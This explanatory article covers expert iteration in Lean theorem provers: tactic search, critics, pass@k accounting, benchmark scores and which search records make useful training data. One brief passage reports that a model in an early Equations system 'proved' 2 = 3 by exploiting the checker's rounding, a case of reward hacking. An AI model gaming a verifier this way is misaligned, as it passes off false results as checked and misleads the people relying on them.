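# Expert iteration in neural theorem proving, and how much proof search the trained model absorbs

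## How a language model proves a theorem in Lean

Neural theorem proving uses neural networks, today mostly language models, to find mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker is a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, and much current work uses one called Lean. Because the check is automatic, a prover can make its own training data. It attempts many statements, keeps the proofs that Lean accepts, trains on them and starts again with the improved model. Researchers call this loop expert iteration. In many systems, the loop also includes a search program that tries the model's suggestions and decides which to pursue.

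### Goals, tactics and the kernel

In Lean, a proof is an expression called a proof term, and the statement it proves is the type of that expression. *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) describes the small kernel that verifies proof terms, which is the only component that must be trusted. People seldom write proof terms by hand. Instead they write tactics, which are commands that each build part of the term. As they work, Lean displays the open goals, which are the statements still to be proved, and the hypotheses available for each. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with new goals.

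Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a short example. Let n, m and k be natural numbers and assume that n ≤ m; the assumption has the name `h₀`. The theorem is that n + k ≤ m + k. Four tactics prove it:

| Goal | Tactic | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| n + k ≤ m + k | `induction k` | Two goals: n + 0 ≤ m + 0, and n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 with the new hypothesis n + k ≤ m + k |
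| n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact h₀` | Nothing |
| n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 | `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | n + k ≤ m + k |
| n + k ≤ m + k | `exact k_ih` | Nothing |

Induction splits the theorem into the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The tactic `exact` closes a goal by supplying a fact that matches it. In the first case that fact is the assumption `h₀`, since adding zero changes nothing. In the second, the tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using a theorem from Lean's library, which states that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. The last goal looks just like the original theorem, but the induction hypothesis, `k_ih`, now states the same thing, so `exact` can use it to close the goal.

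Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that tactics can be untrusted programs, because Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel verifies the term they generate. Lample and colleagues run that check after every tactic because they found that tactics sometimes build incorrect proofs. A bad suggestion from a language model therefore wastes computing time but does no other harm.

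The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement captures what a mathematician meant. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one proposition in a large formalization project had hypotheses that could never hold. An AI agent still produced a valid but worthless proof of it, because anything follows from an impossible assumption.

### Why proof search branches

A prover could begin the example with induction on k, try induction on n, or look for a library lemma that proves the goal directly. Only one of these attempts has to succeed. But if the prover uses `induction k`, it must prove both resulting goals, the zero case and the successor case.

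Proving a goal takes one tactic that works and a proof of every subgoal that tactic leaves. Lample and colleagues represent the search as a hypergraph whose nodes are goals. Each tactic is an edge from a goal to the set of subgoals it leaves, which may be empty. A goal counts as solved when at least one of its tactics leaves no subgoals or only solved ones. It counts as invalid when Lean has rejected every tactic the model proposed for it, or when the tactics lead only to invalid goals. A finished proof is a tree inside this hypergraph, with one tactic at each goal and an empty set at the end of every branch.

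Programs that play chess and Go also search trees of moves, but proving theorems is harder in several ways. The number of possible tactics is infinite. To prove that some real number x satisfies x + 3 = 0, for example, the prover has to come up with −3 itself because there is no finite list of moves to choose from. A poor tactic can also leave a goal that is impossible to prove, whereas a poor move in Go may still leave the game winnable. For example, applying transitivity through n is a valid step that turns the goal n + k ≤ m + k into two goals, n + k ≤ n and n ≤ m + k. The first is false whenever k is at least 1, so any further work on that branch is wasted. The number of goals also grows exponentially with depth, so the prover must be selective about which tactics it tries and which goals it returns to.

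### The policy and the critic

The policy is the language model that proposes tactics. It takes the open goals and hypotheses as Lean prints them and outputs a tactic as text. Han and colleagues trained theirs on mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, which then held over 46,000 lemmas. The model learned to predict each tactic a human had written from the goals and hypotheses at that point in the proof. Earlier provers often filled in fixed templates, first a command and then its arguments, whereas a language model can write any tactic, including terms such as the −3 above.

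The critic, or value function, estimates how provable a goal is or how long its proof will be. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used one network of 774 million parameters both to suggest tactics and to act as the critic, with a keyword in the prompt to select the task. As the critic, the network outputs one of eleven letters. One letter stands for goals that earlier searches failed to prove, one for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and the other nine for progressively shorter proofs. The search program uses the letters' probabilities to compute a score between 0 (no proof expected) and 1 (a very short proof expected).

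In Lample and colleagues' system, a critic estimates the chance of finding a proof for each subgoal, and the program multiplies these estimates. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the tactic has a value of 0.45. Multiplying the estimates treats the subgoals as independent, which Lample and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

It is hard to tell from the published numbers how much a critic helps. Polu and colleagues compared a model that searched without a critic to a second model that used one. In one attempt per statement, the first model proved 46.7% of held-out statements from mathlib and 28.4% of competition problems, while the second proved 56.3% and 28.5%. The second model had also trained on proofs that the first one found, so the gain of about ten points on mathlib can't be credited to the critic alone.

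### Best-first search, step by step

The search program decides where to spend effort. Han and colleagues describe the simplest common version, best-first search, which keeps a queue of unfinished proofs in order of their scores:

1. Put the theorem into the queue as the only entry.
2. Take out the entry with the highest score and give its open goals to the policy.
3. Sample several tactics from the policy and run each of them in Lean.
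4. Discard the tactics that raise an error. Each of the others yields a new unfinished proof, which goes back into the queue with a score of its own.
5. Stop when an entry has no open goals left, when the queue is empty, or when the time or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each entry in this queue is a complete proof state, with all of its open goals. After `induction k` the example's state has two goals, and the search succeeds only when it reaches a state with none, so it cannot finish without proving both. The search repeats some work because the same subgoal can appear in many states. Lample and colleagues separate goals that do not depend on each other, so one proof of a subgoal can be used in every branch that needs it. In each round, their program also follows a whole partial proof down to its unexplored goals, expands all of them together, and passes the new estimates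 back up to the theorem.

The scores can come from a critic. Without one, the program can add up the log-probabilities that the policy assigned to the tactics so far, and so favor the proofs that are most probable under the policy. Every further tactic lowers that sum, which disadvantages long proofs. Jiang and colleagues mention a system, BFS-Prover, that corrects the sum for length. If all scores are equal and the queue has no limits, best-first search becomes breadth-first search.

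In experiments by Polu and colleagues, one attempt to prove a theorem could expand up to 512 states and sample eight tactics from each state, for a total of up to 4,096 tactics.

### Writing one tactic or the whole proof

The provers described so far work one step at a time. The policy writes a tactic, Lean runs it, and the policy sees the exact goals that result. A recent example is *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), an open system that proves 50.8% of a standard set of competition problems within 16 attempts, using roughly a ninetieth of the computation that HyperTree Proof Search used.

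A whole-proof prover takes a theorem and generates a complete proof without access to the intermediate goals. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai et al., 2026) places the DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover models in this class. Such a model has to predict which goals `induction k` will leave, and a wrong lemma name in the tenth line makes the proof fail even if the first nine lines are correct. But it needs no search program, since one can sample many proofs and submit each to Lean. It can also plan later tactics before choosing the first.

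The two approaches are no longer clearly distinct. In agentic provers, a language model writes Lean code and revises it using the error messages. Larger pipelines break a theorem into lemmas and send each one to a separate prover. These systems also search, but part of the search now takes place in text that the model writes for itself.

### Pass@k

Provers sample at random, so one run may fail where the next succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It came into wide use through a paper on program writing by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

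$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k samples, picked at random from the n, are all failures. For example, if one of four samples succeeds and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.5. Chen and colleagues show that an estimate computed directly from the observed success rate is biased and, on average, too low. Here that rate is one in four, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.44.

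*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Attempts are not independent if the prover learns from its earlier failures. Sampling settings also affect the results. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature (little randomness) was best for pass@1 and a high one for pass@100, since variety helps when there are many attempts.

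In programming, pass@k is somewhat artificial because a user rarely has the hidden tests needed to identify the correct sample. In Lean, the kernel checks each attempt, so making k attempts and keeping whichever proof passes is a good way to prove a theorem.

### Two benchmarks and their current scores

Two collections of problems appear throughout this research. miniF2F has 488 formal statements of problems from high-school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, half for validation and half for testing. Chung and colleagues report proofs of all 244 test problems, two of them with help from another model's proof in ordinary language. PutnamBench has 672 Lean statements of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. According to Asher and colleagues, several systems now report proofs of all of them.

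When *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas et al.) introduced its problems in 2024, existing provers could solve only a handful of them; its slides put every tested method at 1% or less. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Logical Intelligence's system reached a perfect score, that it found and repaired 28 faulty formalizations along the way, and that the maintainers accepted the corrections.

### What counts as an attempt

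For a whole-proof model, pass@32 means 32 written proofs, but Polu and colleagues count an entire best-first search as one attempt, so their pass@8 allows up to 32,768 tactics per theorem. In the forum thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos*, opened by Xue (2026), Jason Rute, a co-author of Han's, recounts that the term was used first for single samples, then for tree searches, then for single samples again, and later for agents that may call a model thousands of times in one attempt. Some authors now write products such as pass@64×1000, while others count only the outer runs.

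All the scores below are on miniF2F. The HyperTree Proof Search score comes from the survey by Jiang and colleagues, and the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 score comes from *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026).

| Prover | Score | Reported as | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues, second model | 35.5% (validation) | pass@8 | A best-first search of up to 512 expansions with 8 tactics each |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% (test) | pass@64 | A tree search |
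| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% (test) | pass@8192 | One written proof |
| Goedel-Architect | 99.2% (test) | pass@1 | A plan of lemmas, up to 8 revisions of it, and the proof attempts for every lemma |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that budgets for tree search generally cannot be converted into a common pass@N. Even a single attempt on PutnamBench can involve a lot of work. Goedel-Architect solves 75.6% of the benchmark at pass@1, but its first plan accounts for only 29.8%, and the rest comes from up to 16 rounds of revision. Logical Intelligence launched its prover once per problem in each run, and the average proof took 2,538 calls to Lean's checker and cost about $74. But a system with a low k can also be inexpensive. Goedel-Architect's whole run over the benchmark cost $294, while Chung and colleagues estimate the cost of a single run of Hilbert, a rival pipeline that scores 70.0% at pass@1840,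 at roughly $163,000.

A reported solve rate measures the combined performance of a policy and a search program under a given budget, so it does not show how much each contributes. Separating their contributions would require running the same policy without the search program and stating the budget for that run. This comparison is interesting for expert iteration because the policy is trained on proofs that the search found, and the comparison would show what the policy can prove alone after that training.

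## The loop of searching and training

A search program can find proofs that the policy would seldom write by itself, and the policy can then train on those proofs. Anthony, Tian and Barber named this method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

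### The expert and the apprentice

In expert iteration for games, the expert is a tree search that examines many continuations before choosing a move, so it plays well but slowly. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses a move immediately and learns to imitate the expert. After training, the network guides the search, which makes the expert stronger, and the next round begins. In theorem proving, the expert is the policy together with its search program, and the apprentice is the raw policy, meaning the policy without search.

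*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why expert iteration needs both search and a neural network. Search can find a strong move in one position but learns nothing that would help in another, while a network applies what it has learned to new positions. The paper treats expert iteration as a form of policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly replaces a policy with an improved one. The simplest version of policy iteration looks one step ahead to find the improvement, whereas a tree search looks many steps ahead.

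For a prover, write π_k for the policy after k rounds and D_k for the pairs of a goal g and a tactic t that occur in the proofs found so far. The next policy is the one that makes these tactics as probable as possible:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(g,t)\in D_k} \log \pi(t \mid g)$$

Training on D_k is ordinary supervised learning, so any improvement has to come from the proofs in D_k. These can improve the policy because search lets it prove statements that the raw policy would usually miss.

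One-off distillation also trains a network to copy an expert, but it stops after the first round, so the expert never improves. Anthony and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work on Atari games that trained networks this way. In their Hex experiments, later apprentices beat earlier experts, an early sign that a network can take over some of the work of a search.

In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, the network plays the game or writes the proof without search, and training makes the choices that led to success more probable. The network therefore has to discover good solutions as well as generalize from them. In the game of Hex, expert iteration trained a stronger network than REINFORCE did.

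Searching more with an unchanged network also solves additional problems. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that training helped, unless someone compares it with what the same search effort achieves without training.

### One round in Lean

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) credits Polu and colleagues with first applying expert iteration to theorem proving. Polu and colleagues trace the method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which trains a network on the results of its own tree search.

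They start with a base model, a language model that has trained on web text, on mathematics and finally on human proofs from mathlib. It can suggest tactics but cannot yet act as a critic. It searches once for a proof of each of about 25,000 training statements from mathlib, and the results train the first model that can do both jobs. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Search once for a proof of every training statement with the current model, within the usual limits of 512 states and eight tactics from each.
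2. Discard the searches that found no proof.
3. Take the steps of each proof as examples for the policy. Take the goals that the search visited as examples for the critic, labeled with the length of their shortest known proof, or as unproved if the search found none.
4. Combine these examples with those from all earlier rounds, remove the duplicates and add the human tactics from mathlib.
5. Fine-tune the base model on the whole collection for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data. The result is the model for the next round.

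The last step always starts from the base model, so only the collection of proofs carries over between rounds, not the weights. An easy statement gets a proof in nearly every round, and its steps would pile up in the training data if duplicates were not removed. Polu and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all rounds was important for keeping the process stable. They describe the result as, in effect, a single proof tree for each statement, which every new search can add to.

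The critic's labels are less reliable than the policy's examples. Lean has checked every proof step in the policy's examples, but a provable goal can be labeled unproved because the search didn't explore it enough.

### What eight rounds changed

Over eight rounds, pass@1 on held-out mathlib statements rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The gains followed a logarithmic curve, so pass@1 rose about as much from the fourth model to the eighth as from the second to the fourth. Scores on competition problems improved later and by less.

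The share of training statements that the search had proved rose from 67.8% to 76.0%. By the last round, the search had generated more than 90% of the training data. Mathlib already contains human proofs of all these statements, and the base model had trained on those proofs, so the additional proofs were useful even where a correct one was available. Polu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model finds original proofs of statements it has already proved, and because each round it also proves a few slightly harder statements, whose proofs help it in the next round.

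The average length of the proofs that the model found for training statements fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0, even though the later average includes about 2,000 more statements, which were presumably harder. Shorter proofs suit a search because each step is another chance to take a wrong branch. But Polu and colleagues count a compound tactic, which chains several commands, as one step. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter in a more recent prover, Reaper-1. On 151 problems that three successive versions all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66. Lean also needed more time to run each tactic. Some of the work had moved from the search into the tactics, so a falling step count overstates how much simpler the proofs have become.

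The 62.6% is also still the expert's score, because each attempt is a full search. Retraining had changed both the policy and the critic that guide the search, which made the expert stronger on the same budget.

### Searching without retraining

To find out whether the training was worthwhile, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that skipped it and always used the first model, while the original loop used the latest one. In every round, both loops made 16 more attempts at each held-out statement, and the researchers counted how many statements each loop had proved so far.

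The loop with training uses more computation than the search-only loop because it also searches for proofs of the training statements and updates the model, so a direct comparison would favor it. One search takes about 0.1 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, so a single pass over the 25,000 training statements takes around 2,500 hours. Polu and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the search-only loop's results and shifted it to estimate what that loop would have proved if it had spent all the extra computation on the held-out statements. Expert iteration still proved more than this estimate, and its total grew at a clearly faster rate. A similar comparison on artificial inequalities also favored training.

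Without this control, the whole improvement could have come from more sampling. A prover that samples at random will keep finding a few more proofs for as long as it runs, even if it learns nothing. The control also favors search, because it counts all the training compute against one set of held-out statements. The trained model can go on to prove other statements, while extra searches help only with the statements being searched.

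The comparison has two weaknesses. Polu and colleagues estimated the adjusted curve instead of measuring it. Also, the total for expert iteration pools proofs from a series of models that probably fail on different statements, so some of the lead may come from variety. Variety can't explain the whole lead, though, because pass@1, which measures each model separately, also rose.

### Sixteen samples and no tree

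Goedel-Prover keeps the loop but has no tree search. In each round, the model writes 16 whole proofs for each statement, and Lean checks them. For every solved statement, Lin and colleagues add one correct proof to the training data, chosen at random if there are several. They then fine-tune the same base model on the entire collection, much as Polu and colleagues did.

The expert in this system is the policy itself with 16 tries and a proof checker. If the policy proves a statement with probability p in one sample, the chance of at least one proof in 16 independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. For p = 5%, this is 56%. Training on a proof found this way can then teach the policy to write it on the first attempt instead of about once in 20 attempts.

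The first round is an exception because its proofs came from another team's model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. By the definitions above, that round is distillation, and the loop starts in the second round.

Lin and colleagues also kept enlarging the pool of statements. They trained language models to translate informal problems into Lean, and added the translations to a fixed set of 140,000 statements from Lean Workbook, an existing collection. The table gives their counts for some of the rounds.

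| Round | Translated statements | Of these, with a proof | Lean Workbook statements with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

Between rounds 4 and 6, with no new statements, the number of proofs grew by only 4%. It doubled in round 7, when the pool of statements nearly doubled. Most of the added statements were second translations of existing problems, written in a different style. Lin and colleagues found that training on both styles gave a slightly better prover than training on either alone. The number of Lean Workbook statements with a proof rose by almost half over the whole run, though that set of statements was fixed. These totals are cumulative, and every round drew 16 new samples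 per statement, so some of that rise would have come from sampling alone.

The finished model proves 57.6% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@32. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the first-round expert, proves 54.9% with 3,200 samples and 58.5% with 25,600. Training therefore raised the score as much as drawing at least 100 times as many samples from the original expert would have. However, the gain is partly due to the new statements, and this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the loop.

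Finding proofs takes most of the compute in such a round. For the full pool, Lin and colleagues report 6 hours of generation on 64 H100s, 10 hours of checking on 8,000 CPUs, and about 12 hours of training per epoch on 4 H100s. Generation takes eight times as many H100-hours as an epoch of training.

Without a tree, expert iteration comes close to a policy-gradient method. REINFORCE moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

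$$R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where y is the proof that the policy wrote for the statement x and R is the reward. If R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, the failures drop out, and each success contributes exactly what supervised training on that proof would. The remaining differences lie in how Lin and colleagues handle the data. They keep one proof per statement however often the model solves it, they reuse proofs from earlier rounds, and they restart from the base model.

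Lin and colleagues continued training their finished model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several proofs of the same statement and also learns from the failures. The score on miniF2F rose from 57.5% to 60.5% at pass@32, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% at pass@3200. The average reward kept rising after the model had stopped solving more problems. GRPO rewards a model for proving the same statement more often, whereas pass@k counts each statement once. In expert iteration with one proof per statement, a model gains nothing extra from proving a statement repeatedly. The model also began to overuse `try`, a Lean command that runs a tactic and carries on even if it fails, with uses per proof rising from 1.5 to 5.2.

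### Ten million searches a round

For BFS-Prover-V2, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept tree search but ran the loop at a larger scale. The prover writes one tactic at a time, and the expert is the current prover combined with best-first search. It works on about 3 million statements, most of which language models translated from informal problems. Each round runs some 10 million tree searches, roughly three per statement and about 400 times as many as Polu and colleagues ran on mathlib in one round.

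Xin and colleagues describe the loop as a variant of AlphaZero and a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every tactic on a successful proof path and 0 for all others. The update is again supervised fine-tuning, on a filtered selection of the successful tactics. After an ordinary round, they train the latest model for one more epoch, so the weights carry over between rounds in this system.

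Eventually the scores level off. Xin and colleagues think that the model has by then settled into a few ways of proving things and no longer explores enough to find new ones. To fix this, they use a "soft reset," in which the current prover solves all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs. They discard the old training data, filter the new proofs heavily, and train a new model from the base model on the proofs that remain. The new model's score on miniF2F is lower at first, but after more rounds it passes the previous peak.

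The published curve fits their explanation, but a reset changes the proofs, the filter and the starting weights at once, so we can't tell from the curve which change restores progress. Fresh weights alone are probably not enough, because Polu and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round and still saw diminishing gains.

The larger of the two models, with 32 billion parameters, proves 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems when Xin and colleagues pool its attempts. Adding a planner raises this to 95.1%. The planner is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, which breaks a theorem into lemmas for the prover and revises the plan when the prover gets stuck. Xin and colleagues did not use the planner in the training loop, so the prover did not learn to imitate their strongest expert, the combined system that produced the nine-point gain.

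### The loop in 2026

Several provers from 2026 still train this way. Two of them, NanoProof and Reaper-1, follow the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka replaced separate rounds with a continuous process. Their prover stores the proofs it finds in a buffer and trains on these and on human proofs, which keep the process stable. The expert is the current network with Monte Carlo tree search. This method repeatedly follows a path down the tree, favoring branches that look promising or that it has seldom tried, then updates the estimates along the path with what it finds.

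Their program also chooses which of about 97,000 statements to attempt. It gives less weight to statements the prover has solved several times in a row or has never solved, so most of the effort goes to statements at the edge of the prover's ability. Polu and colleagues, by contrast, gave each mathlib statement one search per round, regardless of difficulty.

Wang and colleagues deliberately strengthened the expert during training. Reaper-1 has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on about 25,000 competition problems in five stages. The search limit doubles from each stage to the next, rising from 512 simulations (single passes down the tree) to 8,192. In tests with the limit fixed at 8,192, the number of miniF2F problems solved at pass@8 rose from 134 of 244 before the first stage to 191 after the last. Because the test limit was fixed, the gain can't have come from allowing more search in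 the test. The five stages took 60 days of A100 time, compared with about 2,000 for Polu and colleagues' largest run, although Reaper-1 started from a much more capable language model.

The first stage brought the largest early improvement, and progress had slowed by the third and fourth. *OptProver* (2026), which applies expert iteration to theorems about mathematical optimization, reports the same pattern. Pass@1 and pass@32 both jumped in the first round and rose less in each later round. According to the paper, the loop quickly masters easy and moderate problems, and those that remain have long proofs with little room for error. Wang and colleagues got further gains in their last stage by making eight attempts per problem and updating the model after small batches of problems.

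An expert can also search by correcting its own mistakes. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that recent provers sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the prover writes a proof and repeatedly revises its latest failed attempt until the proof is correct or the budget runs out. Successful sequences of revisions become training examples for repair, and problems solved on the first attempt become examples for writing proofs directly. Regular retraining matters because the prover's mistakes change as it improves, and after several revisions it makes errors that never occur in a first draft. The expert is the policy with repeated attempts, and the apprentice learns to revise failed attempts as well as write the final proof.

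## What a search leaves in the training data

A search tries far more tactics than it keeps. One attempt in Polu and colleagues' system could run up to 4,096 tactics, while its average proof had four or five. The policy can learn only from the parts of the search that go into the training data, so a prover's designers have to decide what to include. They can include only the finished proof, add anything else the search proved, or record the search's choices, including those that did not lead to a proof.

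### One tree and three training sets

The theorem n + k ≤ m + k, with the assumption `h₀` that n ≤ m, again serves as an example. Suppose the policy proposes three tactics for it, and the search visits the theorem ten times and picks one of the three on each visit:

```
n + k ≤ m + k
├─ apply le_of_eq   (2 visits)
│    └─ n + k = m + k           rw add_comm, no proof found
├─ transitivity n   (3 visits)
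│    ├─ n + k ≤ n               rw add_comm, no proof found
│    └─ n ≤ m + k               exact le_add_right h₀
└─ induction k      (5 visits)
     ├─ n + 0 ≤ m + 0           exact h₀
     └─ n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1   rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff
          └─ n + k ≤ m + k      exact k_ih
```

The first tactic replaces the inequality with an equation that is false whenever n is smaller than m. The second is the transitivity step described earlier, which leaves the impossible goal n + k ≤ n. Both branches are dead ends, but Lean doesn't report this and still accepts legal steps in them, such as `rw add_comm`, which swaps the terms of a sum. Transitivity also leaves a true goal, n ≤ m + k, which the search proves with a library lemma. That proof is correct but doesn't help prove the theorem, because the other goal is impossible.

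The three rules turn this tree into different training pairs:

| Goal | Tactic | Final proof only | Every solved goal | Every visited goal, weighted by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n + k ≤ m + k (the theorem) | `induction k` | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| n + k ≤ m + k (the theorem) | `transitivity n` | No | No | 0.3 |
| n + k ≤ m + k (the theorem) | `apply le_of_eq` | No | No | 0.2 |
| n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact h₀` | Yes | Yes | 1 |
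| n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 | `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| n + k ≤ m + k (with `k_ih`) | `exact k_ih` | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| n ≤ m + k | `exact le_add_right h₀` | No | Yes | 1 |
| n + k = m + k | `rw add_comm` | No | No | 1 |
| n + k ≤ n | `rw add_comm` | No | No | 1 |

Keeping only the final proof gives four goal-tactic pairs, keeping all solved goals gives five, and keeping all visited goals gives nine. Trained on the visited goals, the policy learns to put half its probability for the theorem's initial goal on tactics that lead nowhere. Under all three rules, each example pairs a single goal with a single tactic, so even the data from all visited goals does not record that the search tried one branch, gave up on it and returned to another.

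Training a network to copy the search's preferences comes from game-playing programs, where there is a good argument for it. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compares two training targets, the single move the search chose and the search's average preference over all moves. The second target makes the network most accurate where the choice of move matters most. It also ranks moves the search did not choose, which is useful because the network will guide the next search, and that search has to evaluate every available move.

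### How HyperTree Proof Search works

Lample and colleagues tested all three kinds of record with HyperTree Proof Search. For each tactic t at each goal g, their program stores N(g,t), the number of times the search has chosen the tactic, and W(g,t), the sum of the values those visits returned. Q = W/N is the tactic's average value, and an untried tactic starts at 0.5. The program repeats selection, expansion and back-propagation until it finds a proof or exhausts its budget.

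Selection starts at the theorem and picks, at each goal, the tactic that maximizes

$$Q(g,t) + c\,P_\theta(t\mid g)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{t'} N(g,t')}}{1+N(g,t)}$$

Here P_θ(t | g) is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The first term favors tactics that have done well so far. The second favors tactics that the policy considers likely but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a tactic collects visits. (The full formula also counts selections still in progress, so that several can run together without all choosing the same branch.)

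Selection here follows every goal that the chosen tactic leaves and ends with a partial proof, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo tree search follows a single path. A search that followed one goal at a time could overlook a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. Following all of them is practical because most tactics leave only one or two.

In the expansion step, the policy samples tactics for each unexplored goal. The program runs them in Lean and adds the valid ones to the hypergraph. If several tactics lead to the same subgoals, it keeps only one, which in Lean is the fastest. It also updates the lists of solved and invalid goals and removes tactics that lead to an invalid goal.

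Back-propagation passes values up from the newly expanded goals. A solved goal has the value 1, an invalid goal 0, and any other goal the critic's estimate of its chance of being provable. For a goal further up, the program multiplies the values of the subgoals g₁, …, g_m that its chosen tactic leaves:

$$v(g) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} v(g_i)$$

It then adds v(g) to W(g,t) and 1 to N(g,t) for every tactic in the partial proof.

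Lample and colleagues illustrate one pass with numbers. The search has chosen a tactic at the theorem once before, so N = 1, and W = 0.5. The tactic leaves two goals, A and B. The chosen tactic for A leaves A₁ and A₂, and the one for B leaves B₁. During expansion, a new tactic closes A₁, which gets the value 1, while the critic values A₂ at 0.1 and B₁ at 0.4. The value of A is therefore 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the value of B is 0.4, and the value of the theorem is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. At the theorem, N rises to 2 and W to 0.54, so the tactic's average falls from 0.5 to 0.27. A rival tactic has an average of 0.3, so the next pass is more likely to choose a different tactic. The average fell even though the pass closed A₁, because the proof also needs A₂, which seems hard.

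### Minimal proofs against copied choices

Besides Lean, Lample and colleagues used Metamath, whose only rule is substitution and whose library holds about 37,000 theorems, and Equations, a small system they built for proving identities such as sin 2x = 2 sin x cos x from elementary rules. They compared the training sets on Metamath and Equations because Lean experiments need a lot of CPU time.

Expert iteration trains on whatever the checker accepts, including any false proofs. In an early version of Equations, the trained model was able to prove that 2 = 3 because the checker evaluated constants approximately. The model repeatedly took exponentials of both sides until it had two numbers so small that the computer rounded both to zero.

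In the table, the Metamath scores are pass@8, and the Equations scores are the share of 160 identities that the system proved at least once during training. For the rule that copies the search's choices, Lample and colleagues kept only goals with enough visits and tactics with a high enough score.

| Training pairs for the policy | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
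| Visited goals, with the search's own choices | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Minimal proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Minimal proofs of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

The best training sets left out the record of exploration. On Metamath validation, the model trained on minimal proofs of the theorem scored 17 points higher than the one trained to copy the search's choices. On Equations, the model trained on minimal proofs of every solved goal scored more than twice as high as the one trained to copy. Copying seems to have made the Metamath model worse. Before this training, when it had learned only from human proofs, it scored 61.0% on validation in a separate test, over nine points more than after training on the search's choices. On Equations, a model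 without this training never got beyond 36%, so copying added almost nothing.

Most of the gain came from keeping only the minimal proofs, rather than from leaving out the dead ends. The set with all proofs of the theorem also contains no dead ends, yet on Equations it scored 37.5%, the same as the copied choices. Valid proofs can contain detours, especially the first ones a search finds. The system's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin x took 353 steps, and the shortest it found later took 69. For cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin² x, the count fell from 130 to 27. The training data can therefore include some of the search's detours even when every recorded step belongs to a proof, and a policy presumably learns them along with the useful steps.

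Training a model to copy the search's visit counts may work less well in mathematics than in games because the counts measure how much effort the search spent on each branch. A branch can collect many visits because the critic overrates it and the search never finishes it. A completed proof also shows for certain that its tactics work, and visit counts add little to that.

The choice of record made much less difference on new theorems. The system searched the Metamath validation theorems during training, so those scores partly reflect proofs it had already found. On the test theorems, which it had never searched, training on minimal proofs of the theorem beat training on the copied choices by only three points. Lample and colleagues ran each evaluation once, and with 1,000 test theorems, chance typically shifts a score by about a point and a half. The ablation is therefore good evidence about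 which data helps the system prove the statements it searches during training, but weaker evidence about which data makes a better prover in general.

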